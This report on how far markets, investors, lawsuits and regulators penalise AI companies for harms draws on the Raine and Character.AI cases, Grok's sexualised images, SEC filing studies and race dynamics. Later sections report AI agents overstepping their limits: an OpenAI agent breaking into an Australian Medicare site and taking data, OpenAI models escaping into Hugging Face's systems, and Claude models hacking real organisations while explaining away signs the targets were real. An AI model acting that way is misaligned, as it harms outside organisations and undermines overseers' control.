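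Some of the company's former owners lost little in the bankruptcy. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal that also paid out its investors. Google remained a defendant and joined the settlement, so the families had at least one opponent that could pay.

The bankruptcy could cause new harm. The assets for sale included users' private chats, some of them about self-harm and eating disorders, and Hong reports that the proposed contract put no privacy limits on the buyer. Forty-one states and the District of Columbia objected. A company about to close has no future customers to lose, so its reputation no longer gives it a reason to protect users' chats.

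### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible.

OpenAI had reported about 700 million weekly users earlier that month, and 800 million in early October. The suit may have slowed this growth, but users clearly didn't leave in large numbers. Investors didn't leave either. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, but in October its staff sold some at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March.

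The lawsuits have moved slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In August the San Francisco court was still choosing which lawyers would lead for the families (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

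A penalty costs a company less in present terms the later it has to pay. If a court orders it to pay $100 million five years from now, and it discounts the future at 10% a year, the award is equivalent to paying about $62 million today. But the company could also fear the evidence that lawyers uncover during the case, since internal documents might lead regulators to investigate or more people to sue.

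Few of the people at risk will appear in a lawsuit. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A year later the company faced dozens of private suits. Most of the 1.2 million may have already been in distress when they came to ChatGPT, and it may have helped many of them. Nobody can say how many it helped and how many it made worse without following them over time. A company could therefore face the same lawsuits whether it was doing a great deal of statistical harm or very little.

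### Do users leave when they care?

ChatGPT has kept rising in the annual ranking of American brands by customer loyalty from Brand Keys, a New York consultancy. It entered at 49th in 2023, according to MediaPost. It ranked 40th in 2024 and eighth in 2025 (MediaPost's *AI Brand Jumps The Loyalty Line, ChatGPT Enters The Top 10*), then fifth in September 2026 (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Leaps To No. 5 Brand In Loyalty* (2026)).

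Brand Keys' *2025 Loyalty Leaders* (2025) draws on 77,608 assessments from Americans aged 16 to 65, but its ranking is a limited test. Respondents rate brands they already use, so someone who has abandoned ChatGPT in disgust doesn't lower its score. A brand can also move up the ranking because other brands fall.

Brand Keys surveyed people in August 2025, the month the Raines sued, so ChatGPT's rise from eighth to fifth covers the year in which those lawsuits became widely known. But the 2026 ranking can't show how customers reacted to the Medicare breach described below or to eight states suing OpenAI, because it came out before most people had heard of the breach and a month before the states sued.

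Brand Keys' founder, Robert Passikoff, said the 2026 leaders have "high-frequency, high-dependency relationships" with their customers, which may explain why few leave. Heavy users of peanut butter and Tylenol were also the quickest to come back, and someone who asks ChatGPT for help ten times a day has more habits to change than they did.

But users can leave quickly when they object to something. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the US military's classified work, just after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The app-data company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Within days, OpenAI changed the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans.

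A fourfold increase in deletions can still be small. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Some will have reinstalled it, and the loyalty ranking rose anyway. But the episode shows that switching is easy, so a shortage of alternatives probably doesn't explain why the deaths drew no similar reaction.

One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic had publicly refused the terms, so users who objected to them knew which chatbot to switch to, whereas after a suicide users had no easy way to tell which chatbot was safer. Many adults may also have thought the deaths had little to do with their own risk. Customers who punish a company for a decision they dislike may therefore not punish it for a danger they can't compare across companies.

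### Grok and the people in the pictures

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The harm fell on third parties. The people in the pictures had not asked for them and may never have used Grok, while the users who made the pictures were getting what they wanted and had no reason to leave. Investors showed no sign of alarm. On 6 January 2026, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, though the investors had probably decided earlier. In February, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal valuing xAI at $250 billion.

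Governments reacted faster than the market did. India's IT ministry ordered X to fix Grok on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Nolan reported on 9 January that Musk had restricted Grok's image tools, at first by limiting them on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, including for paying users.

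### A breach that nobody noticed

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent took some non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

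Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach from documents the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the government at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

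Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now has a new argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

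A new law would also apply to OpenAI's rivals, so they would bear some of the consequences of its mistake. OpenAI would lose more if Australian agencies stopped buying from it.

The case also shows how easily a company could keep such an incident quiet. The Australian government learned of this one because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. Albanese had good reason to be angry about the delay, but if companies lose more by reporting late than by never searching, some will stop searching. A firm reporting deadline, with leniency for companies that meet it, would reduce that problem.

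### What the authorities can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The inquiry became public on 30 September, as security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed were drawing attention (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). A spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had issued subpoenas (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

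On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands that each ran to more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

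An investigation brings legal fees and takes up managers' time, but it isn't yet a regulatory penalty. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to change and then fine it for disobeying. So a chatbot company might fear the FTC's orders, and the documents the agency collects, more than an immediate fine.

The states may be a greater financial threat. On the day the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and collecting children's data. Iowa also objects to OpenAI's testing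 of autonomous agents.

These suits could penalize statistical harm that private lawsuits miss, because a state doesn't need each victim to come forward. State consumer laws commonly allow a fine for each violation, often up to several thousand dollars. In the earlier example of bad medical advice to 100,000 people, private claims cost the company only $20 million. If a court counted each patient as a violation and set the fine at $5,000, the company would pay $500 million. Courts rarely go that far, and the state would still have to prove the deception. A company could also reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its chatbot safer.

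The litigation against Meta shows how large such a case can become. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation, which concerned children's safety, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026, nearly three years after the states sued, Meta agreed to settle for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That is about a month of Meta's revenue. Executives at OpenAI will have noticed the settlement, which is far more than any chatbot company is known to have paid over harm to users.

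### What came before each change

Chatbot companies seem to have changed their products mostly in response to press coverage, lawsuits and officials, rather than lost customers, because the dates of the changes mostly follow those events and not customer departures.

| Product | What came first | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Images spread online, about 20 February 2024 | Paused images of people, 22 February 2024 |
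| Character.AI | First death lawsuit, October 2024; FTC inquiry into chatbots and children, September 2025 | Announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, October 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Launched parental controls, 29 September 2025 |
| Grok | Images spread from late December 2025; official action from 2 January 2026 | First limits, 9 January; wider limits, 14 January 2026 |
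| ChatGPT | Users deleted the app, 28 February 2026 | Amended its military contract, early March 2026 |

Only the military contract changed soon after a measurable loss of users, but OpenAI's staff were also criticising it, and the contract was a business decision rather than a safety feature of ChatGPT.

The dates can't prove what caused each change, because companies often faced several pressures at once. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued and nine days before the FTC opened its inquiry into chatbots and children. The inquiry can't have prompted the announcement, but the lawsuit and the newspaper stories about it appeared on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI may also have been working on the controls already. Companies sometimes act because they expect users to leave, and user counts wouldn't reveal that motive.

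Character.AI took longer. It responded to the early lawsuits with a separate model for under-18s and warnings about overuse, but the ban came a year after Garcia sued and about seven weeks after the FTC inquiry began. Several states had also been investigating the company since the first lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

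Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, objected that the ban gave the company no reason to redesign its chatbots, which could also manipulate adults (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). No law or court order required the ban, and when the company went up for sale, the states warned that a buyer could reverse it.

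## Which kinds of AI harm do investors and company filings register?

The best-known chatbot failures do not represent the thousands of AI incidents that drew less attention. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, therefore give a rough idea of which AI harms they expect to cost them money.

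### Matching incidents to filings

For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. For 6,771 incidents, they found no SEC-registered company that had provided or used the AI system. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

A filing written before an incident can warn only of the kind of harm that might occur, so Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents and the warnings in filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information, using a list compiled at MIT. They checked whether the company had mentioned the incident's type of risk in its filings before the incident, and whether it mentioned it in the next filing. A language model did the sorting, and its labels closely matched a human coder's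 on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk in an earlier filing, and it did so again in its next annual filing. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet didn't mention that type of harm in either filing.

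| When the company mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

### Harms to society are mostly missing

Companies mentioned the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They mentioned it for only 4 of 169 incidents (2%) involving harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of news and concentration of power. They never mentioned the type of risk for 41% of the incidents that harmed a person or an organisation, 53% of those that harmed a group, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

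The gap also appears within single companies, so it is not just a result of some companies saying less about AI than others. Alphabet had mentioned the relevant type of risk before the incident for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. The figures were 61% and 4% at Meta, and 60% and zero at Microsoft.

The size of the gap depends on how finely the study divides the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of harms to society that companies never mentioned falls from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%. Under the broad categories, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers also counts as a warning about damage to public knowledge. Those are different harms, so the finer categories make more sense. Still, it is more certain that the gap exists than that the 98% figure is right.

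Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mention a harm when someone can make them pay for it. A person whose data a company misuses can complain, sue or leave, but nobody has a personal claim when the news becomes slightly less reliable. The fraud cases support this explanation. Companies never mentioned the risk in 42% of fraud cases, most of which involved someone else misusing the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so the company rarely bears the victims' losses.

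Tesla warns investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance software, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap have mostly not warned them that people may rely on their chatbots in unsafe ways.

### More warnings, few admissions

Companies now warn about more types of risk. The share of incidents whose type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, that share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% afterwards.

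Companies' own failures seem to have prompted few of the new warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company began to mention a type of risk, and only 6% of them came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Of the 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found a similar increase among more than 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI risks in their annual filings rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though the mentions were often general. About a quarter of all companies listed AI among their risks without mentioning it in the description of their business.

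A general warning is easy to write and may help a company in court if investors sue. Alphabet warns investors in its filings that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies", which covers many possible incidents. A company may include such a warning without fearing the harm enough to spend money on preventing it.

After an incident, companies seldom made their disclosures more specific. They revised an existing warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved in only 23 of the 1,901 cases (1%), and reported the incident itself in another 33. The law may encourage this silence. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, investors can't sue a company simply for leaving something out, but some courts let them sue if it describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. It can therefore be safer for a company to leave out a risk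 than to mention it without disclosing the incident.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched for individual incidents instead of types of risk. They checked company filings from the 12 months after each of 307 incidents at 21 listed companies. Only four incidents (1.3%) appeared recognisably, and for three more the filings mentioned a legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. In 278 cases they found only general language about a similar technology or a similar harm, and 84 of those passages matched both. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the unreported incidents and found nothing their search had missed.

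The two studies agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both use the AI Incident Database, and Alphabet and Meta account for many of the incidents in each study.

Two of the incidents that did appear in filings involved large charges. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. The algorithm's errors mainly hurt Zillow itself. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, which reflects the cost of cutting back Cruise, not the harm to the pedestrian, who received $8 million. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, or the 57 involving errors by generative AI, appeared in filings in either form.

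Chincholikar and Chawla found a disclosure for 2 of 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of 215 limited ones (1.9%). With so few disclosures, their test could reliably detect only a difference of about sevenfold or more, so it remains unclear whether worse harms reach investors more often.

### What a missing warning means

A company can have an adequate incentive to prevent a harm that it never mentions to investors. Amazon's filings had mentioned the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple's before 12 of 72, even though many of these incidents injured workers or failed customers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. An expected loss of $60 million a year would be trivial for a company worth $2 trillion, but the company would still save money by spending $40 million to prevent it.

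Filings also leave out some of the most important AI companies. In the incident databases, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but it wasn't in the sample because it was privately owned. Anthropic wasn't in the sample either. The databases rely on press reports, so they miss most statistical harm.

### How share prices react to AI failures

Share prices come closer to measuring the financial cost of a failure. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the companies lost value. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. That order fits the pattern in the filings, because an inaccurate product gives every customer a reason to leave, while an unfair one may hurt only a minority of customers or people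 who never chose to use it. Companies also compete on accuracy, so investors may have worried that these companies were falling behind their rivals, as they perhaps did when Google's Bard made its mistake about the telescope.

Small companies lost a larger share of their value than big ones, which could happen even if investors judged both equally harshly. A failure that costs $10 million takes 10% off a company worth $100 million but only 0.001% off one worth $1 trillion.

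Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 article by Tianqi Jiang and co-authors, who found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for part of the loss, which would make the price fall less on the day even though the company lost just as much.

But most warnings seem too general to change investors' expectations much. Company size may explain more, since one incident at a very large company will rarely move its share price, whatever the company told investors beforehand. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the incidents whose risk type appeared in filings.

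*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents, several times the loss that Jarrell and Peltzman found after drug recalls. However, the study covers only five companies, so one company could account for most of that average. For example, if four companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average would be 21%.

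Even without such an outlier, an average of five companies is very uncertain. If the standard deviation of their losses is 20 percentage points, the 95% range around an average loss of 21% runs from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%. The five companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without AI incidents. They may already have been in trouble, so their shares might have fallen for other reasons. The study's estimated loss for the rest of the financial industry, 0.13% over three days, is too small to be informative.

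AI news can also distort an event study by moving the index that researchers use for comparison. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) raises this problem for shareholder lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot company's shares fall 6% after a disaster, and the industry index falls 4% because investors now fear regulation of every AI company. If the shares normally move in line with the index, the method attributes a 2% fall to the disaster. If rivals had gained customers instead and the index had risen 1%, it would attribute a 7% fall. The more a failure damages trust in AI generally, the more this method understates the company's loss.

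### Do investors penalise weak safeguards in advance?

Safety incentives would work best if investors marked down careless companies before anyone was hurt. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looks for such a reaction after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew attention to AI's dangers as well as its uses. The paper sorts US companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies fell 2.9% more than expected, while shares in the highest-rated fifth rose 1.0% more than expected.

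The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security. Options that pay out if a share price collapses also became relatively more expensive for companies with weak social scores, but analysts' profit forecasts showed no matching change. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to demand a higher return for the risk of a rare disaster.

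For a company worth $10 billion, four percentage points is $400 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that would pay for a safeguard costing $40 million a year indefinitely. But the company would recover the money only if investors noticed the safeguard, and a general rating of the company's social policies might not reflect it.

The finding also concerns only companies that adopt AI, such as banks and retailers, because Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to separate the use of AI from its development. Their study therefore can't show whether investors penalise Alphabet or Microsoft for weak safeguards.

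Another weakness is that the test measures every company over the same two weeks. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the head of the US central bank signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 share index jumped about 3%. New inflation figures and an interest-rate decision followed within the two weeks. If low-rated companies respond differently to interest rates, that could explain part of the gap. As in the study of cyber incidents, adding companies helps less than it seems to. With an average correlation of just 0.02 between their unexplained returns, 500 companies provide about as much information as 46 independent ones.

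Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for industry and other company characteristics, and the link with AI exposure is harder to explain by interest rates alone. They also tested a second date, 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Low-rated companies again did worse, mostly those with high AI exposure. The second date strengthens the evidence, but two events are still a small sample.

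The early losses didn't last for the companies most exposed to AI. From January 2023 to December 2024, an investor who bought the lowest-rated of them and bet against the highest-rated would have gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang see this gain as the reward for bearing the risk of a disaster. It could also mean that investors had overreacted in 2022, or that low-rated companies happened to have two good years.

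Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, rather than a few dates, to measure how strongly each share moved with news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation had a consistent effect. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the shares that responded most positively to misinformation news later earned about 0.5% a month more than those that responded least positively.

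This seems to contradict the filings, which hardly mention damage to the supply of information. However, Shen's misinformation measure comes from a single group of articles about elections, politics and AI regulation, and it peaks around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shen thinks it mainly reflects how clear AI policy is. Investors may therefore care about what governments will do without caring much about the harm from misinformation.

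The lack of a result for privacy also doesn't mean that privacy failures cost companies nothing. Shen tested whether investors demand an extra return for holding shares that are sensitive to a type of news. Someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies doesn't need an extra return for a risk that affects one company at a time, but the price of each share still falls by its expected loss. Other evidence suggests that investors pay attention to privacy. Wang and Yen found in *Does AI bring value to firms?* that investors value companies' disclosures of AI risks, particularly those about security and data privacy. Shen's method also produced no measure for discrimination, unsafe use or system failures, three of the types that matter most for chatbots and robotaxis.

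### Punished and missed failures

The table combines these studies with the cases described earlier. "Punished" means the company lost something substantial, whether or not its loss matched the harm.

| Failure | How abrupt | Traceable to the company? | Main victim | Possible sanction | Result so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Sudden | Easily | Outsider | Lost permit, damages | Punished | Good, but few cases |
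| Robotaxi near miss on video | Sudden | Easily | Nobody | Restricted permit | Punished | One company |
| Crash with driver assistance switched on | Sudden | Disputed, since a driver was in charge | Customer or outsider | Damages, recall | Probably punished less | Weak |
| Embarrassing chatbot answer | Sudden | Easily | The company itself | Fall in share price | Punished, sometimes far beyond the harm | Weak, because other news may explain the falls |
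| Theft of customers' data | Sudden, but often hidden | Once someone discovers it | Customer | Fall in share price, fines, damages | Lightly punished | Moderate, though the average loss may be due to chance |
| Suicide after long chatbot use | Gradual | Disputed | Customer | Damages, state lawsuits | Partly punished, but not by users leaving | Moderate, with major lawsuits unfinished |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Over days | Easily | Outsider | Official orders, blocked service | Missed by investors, but officials acted | One case |
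| Scams that use AI tools | Sudden for each victim | Rarely, since a criminal is also to blame | Outsider | Few, because the law shields platforms | Mostly missed | Weak |
| Bad advice to many users | Gradual | Rarely | Customer | State consumer lawsuits | Mostly missed | Indirect, because few cases are on record |
| Unfair automated decisions | Gradual | Only with aggregate data | Customer or outsider | Discrimination lawsuits, fines | Mostly missed | Weak |
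| Disinformation and damage to the news supply | Gradual | Rarely | Society | Regulatory fines in some countries | Missed | Good for filings, but nobody has measured the cost to companies |

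## Does the threat of ruin restrain harms that are rare and very large?

No AI company has yet caused a disaster that killed thousands of people or did trillions of dollars of damage. If one did, everyone would notice, and the company would probably not survive. That threat gives companies a reason to prevent such disasters, but the reason stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt them. A company can go bankrupt only once, so a larger disaster costs it nothing extra, however many more people it hurts.

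### The ceiling on a company's loss

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when the harm is larger than everything the injurer owns. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm acts as if the harm were only $30,000, because a court can't take more than that. In the basic model of care, the company no longer minimises x + p(x)H but

x + p(x)y

where y is what it owns, and y is smaller than H. Under strict liability, the less the company owns, the less care it takes, and if it owns little enough it takes none.

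The ceiling also affects the earlier decision of whether to do the dangerous thing at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm. It may build the plant even if the risk outweighs the benefit to society. For an AI company, the comparable decision is whether to develop or release a very capable model.

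Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applied the argument to AI in 2026. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his hypothetical case, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that a company in this position has "little incentive" to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention is costly today.

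If the yearly chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, society's expected loss is $5 billion a year. The company's expected loss is at most $800 million a year, or 16% of society's. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $2.5 billion a year to society but at most $400 million to the company's owners, so they would not buy it at a price of $1 billion a year.

Baker replies that the incentive is real but too small. It can still lead to a good deal of safety, because the first safeguards are usually the most effective. He works through the example of a $5 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. He assumes that the company can lose only $400 billion, since much of its value is goodwill that would disappear in a bankruptcy. The company's incentive is then 8% of society's. In his model, it spends $13.3 million a year on safety, more than a third of the ideal $35.2 million. Because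 each $20 million spent cuts the risk tenfold, this leaves about twelve times as much risk as the ideal budget would.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, where a company that takes due care owes nothing. If a court would treat the safeguard that halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm as due care, buying it would remove the company's whole expected loss of $800 million a year instead of half of it. The company would pay up to that amount for the safeguard, twice as much as under strict liability but still less than a third of the safeguard's value to society.

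This relies on a court still existing after the harm and being able to decide what due care would have been. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants tort law to play a large part in controlling AI risk, concedes that lawsuits are of little use if nobody is left to sue or the legal system has stopped working.

Some safeguards would save the company nothing. With the same 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year, an emergency shut-off that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $4 billion a year to society. But the company would go bankrupt either way, so its owners have no financial reason to install one.

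The 16% may also be too high, because a criminal carries out the attack in Ball's example and a court might put much of the blame on someone other than the company. Some disasters would also do more than $5 trillion of harm. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives an estimate of $16 trillion for COVID-19's cost to the United States alone, twenty times the value of Ball's company.

However, a disaster on that scale would hurt the owners in ways that the ceiling leaves out. Most have other investments that would also lose value, and they and their families could be among the victims. This gives them another reason to be careful, but each owner would bear only a tiny part of the total harm.

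### Ten years without a disaster

Customers and investors also have to know which companies are dangerous. Suppose one company has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance. Over ten years, the first has a 9.6% chance of causing a disaster and the second about 1%. There is about a 90% chance that neither causes a disaster in that time, in which case both look equally safe.

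Even a careful observer learns very little from those ten years. An observer who at first thought a company was equally likely to be either kind would, after ten years without a disaster, still give it a 48% chance of being the dangerous kind. Lowering that to 5% would take about 325 years without a disaster. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the record would be out of date long before then.

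Managers have much the same difficulty. A manager who saves money by letting the yearly risk of disaster rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 still has a 95% chance of seeing five years of higher profits and no disaster. The manager may then sincerely conclude that the old safeguards were a waste.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses this problem. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Customers can't inspect a complicated AI system, so they may wait to see which ones fail, but that is a poor plan if the first failure is catastrophic or irreversible. Companies may not know how dangerous their own systems are either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it would bear the whole loss.

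So a safer company may get no reward from its customers, who know at best the average risk in the industry.

### Why competition makes it worse

Askell and colleagues mainly worry about a race. If being first to develop a new kind of system is worth a lot, a company can improve its chances of winning by spending less time on safety. That worsens its rivals' chances, so they cut back too. They all end up roughly where they started in the race, but with more dangerous systems.

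In a hypothetical market of three equal companies, each worth $800 billion, any company can skip several months of testing. Each company that skips adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. A company that skips while the others test gains $3 billion at their expense, and its own expected loss is only $0.8 billion, so it skips. Once all three skip, none has the $3 billion advantage, each has taken on an expected loss of $0.8 billion, and society faces another $15 billion of expected harm. No company will resume testing unless the others do, because it would fall $3 billion behind.

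Companies are in this race partly because their losses are capped. If each company had to bear the full $5 billion of expected harm from skipping the tests, it would run them regardless of what its rivals did.

Askell and colleagues explain when the argument fails. Being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A company with a very long lead has less need to hurry. Some industries also avoid the problem even though speed is valuable. Drugmakers, for example, want to reach the market early, but regulators, courts and customers make them pay for enough of the harm they cause that they don't compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues also doubt that AI companies care only about profit. They assume it mostly to study the worst case, and warn that treating companies as if they do can make it true.

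The argument is strongest when the leading companies are close together, as they are in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and called for the whole industry to slow down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the race but objects to letting its leaders decide how to run it. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was beating OpenAI. Even if Amodei was sincere, he had investors to satisfy.

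Companies can sometimes escape such a race by agreement. According to Askell and colleagues, this is easier if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and all suffer badly if everyone cheats. American nuclear operators, with their local monopolies, met most of these conditions after Three Mile Island. AI companies would all suffer from a disaster that turned the public against AI, but in a close race a company that slows down alone could lose a lot.

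### What near misses can teach

Disasters often give warning, although the calculation about ten quiet years assumed they don't. If a kind of failure is harmless 50 times for every time it causes a disaster, we learn much more by counting the harmless cases than by waiting for the disaster.

| Over ten years | 1-in-100 yearly risk | 1-in-1,000 yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 9.6% | 1% |
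| Average number of near misses | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of three or more near misses | 88% | 1.4% |

With near misses on record, the two companies no longer look alike. But someone has to notice the near misses and report them.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

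The two organisations that Anthropic reached before it published its account of the break-ins had not noticed them. No customer or investor could have punished Anthropic for incidents that even the victims didn't know about. Anthropic looked for incidents because a rival had published an embarrassing report about itself.

The incidents were more informative than they first seemed. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, which had arguably been reasonable to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September, its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was.

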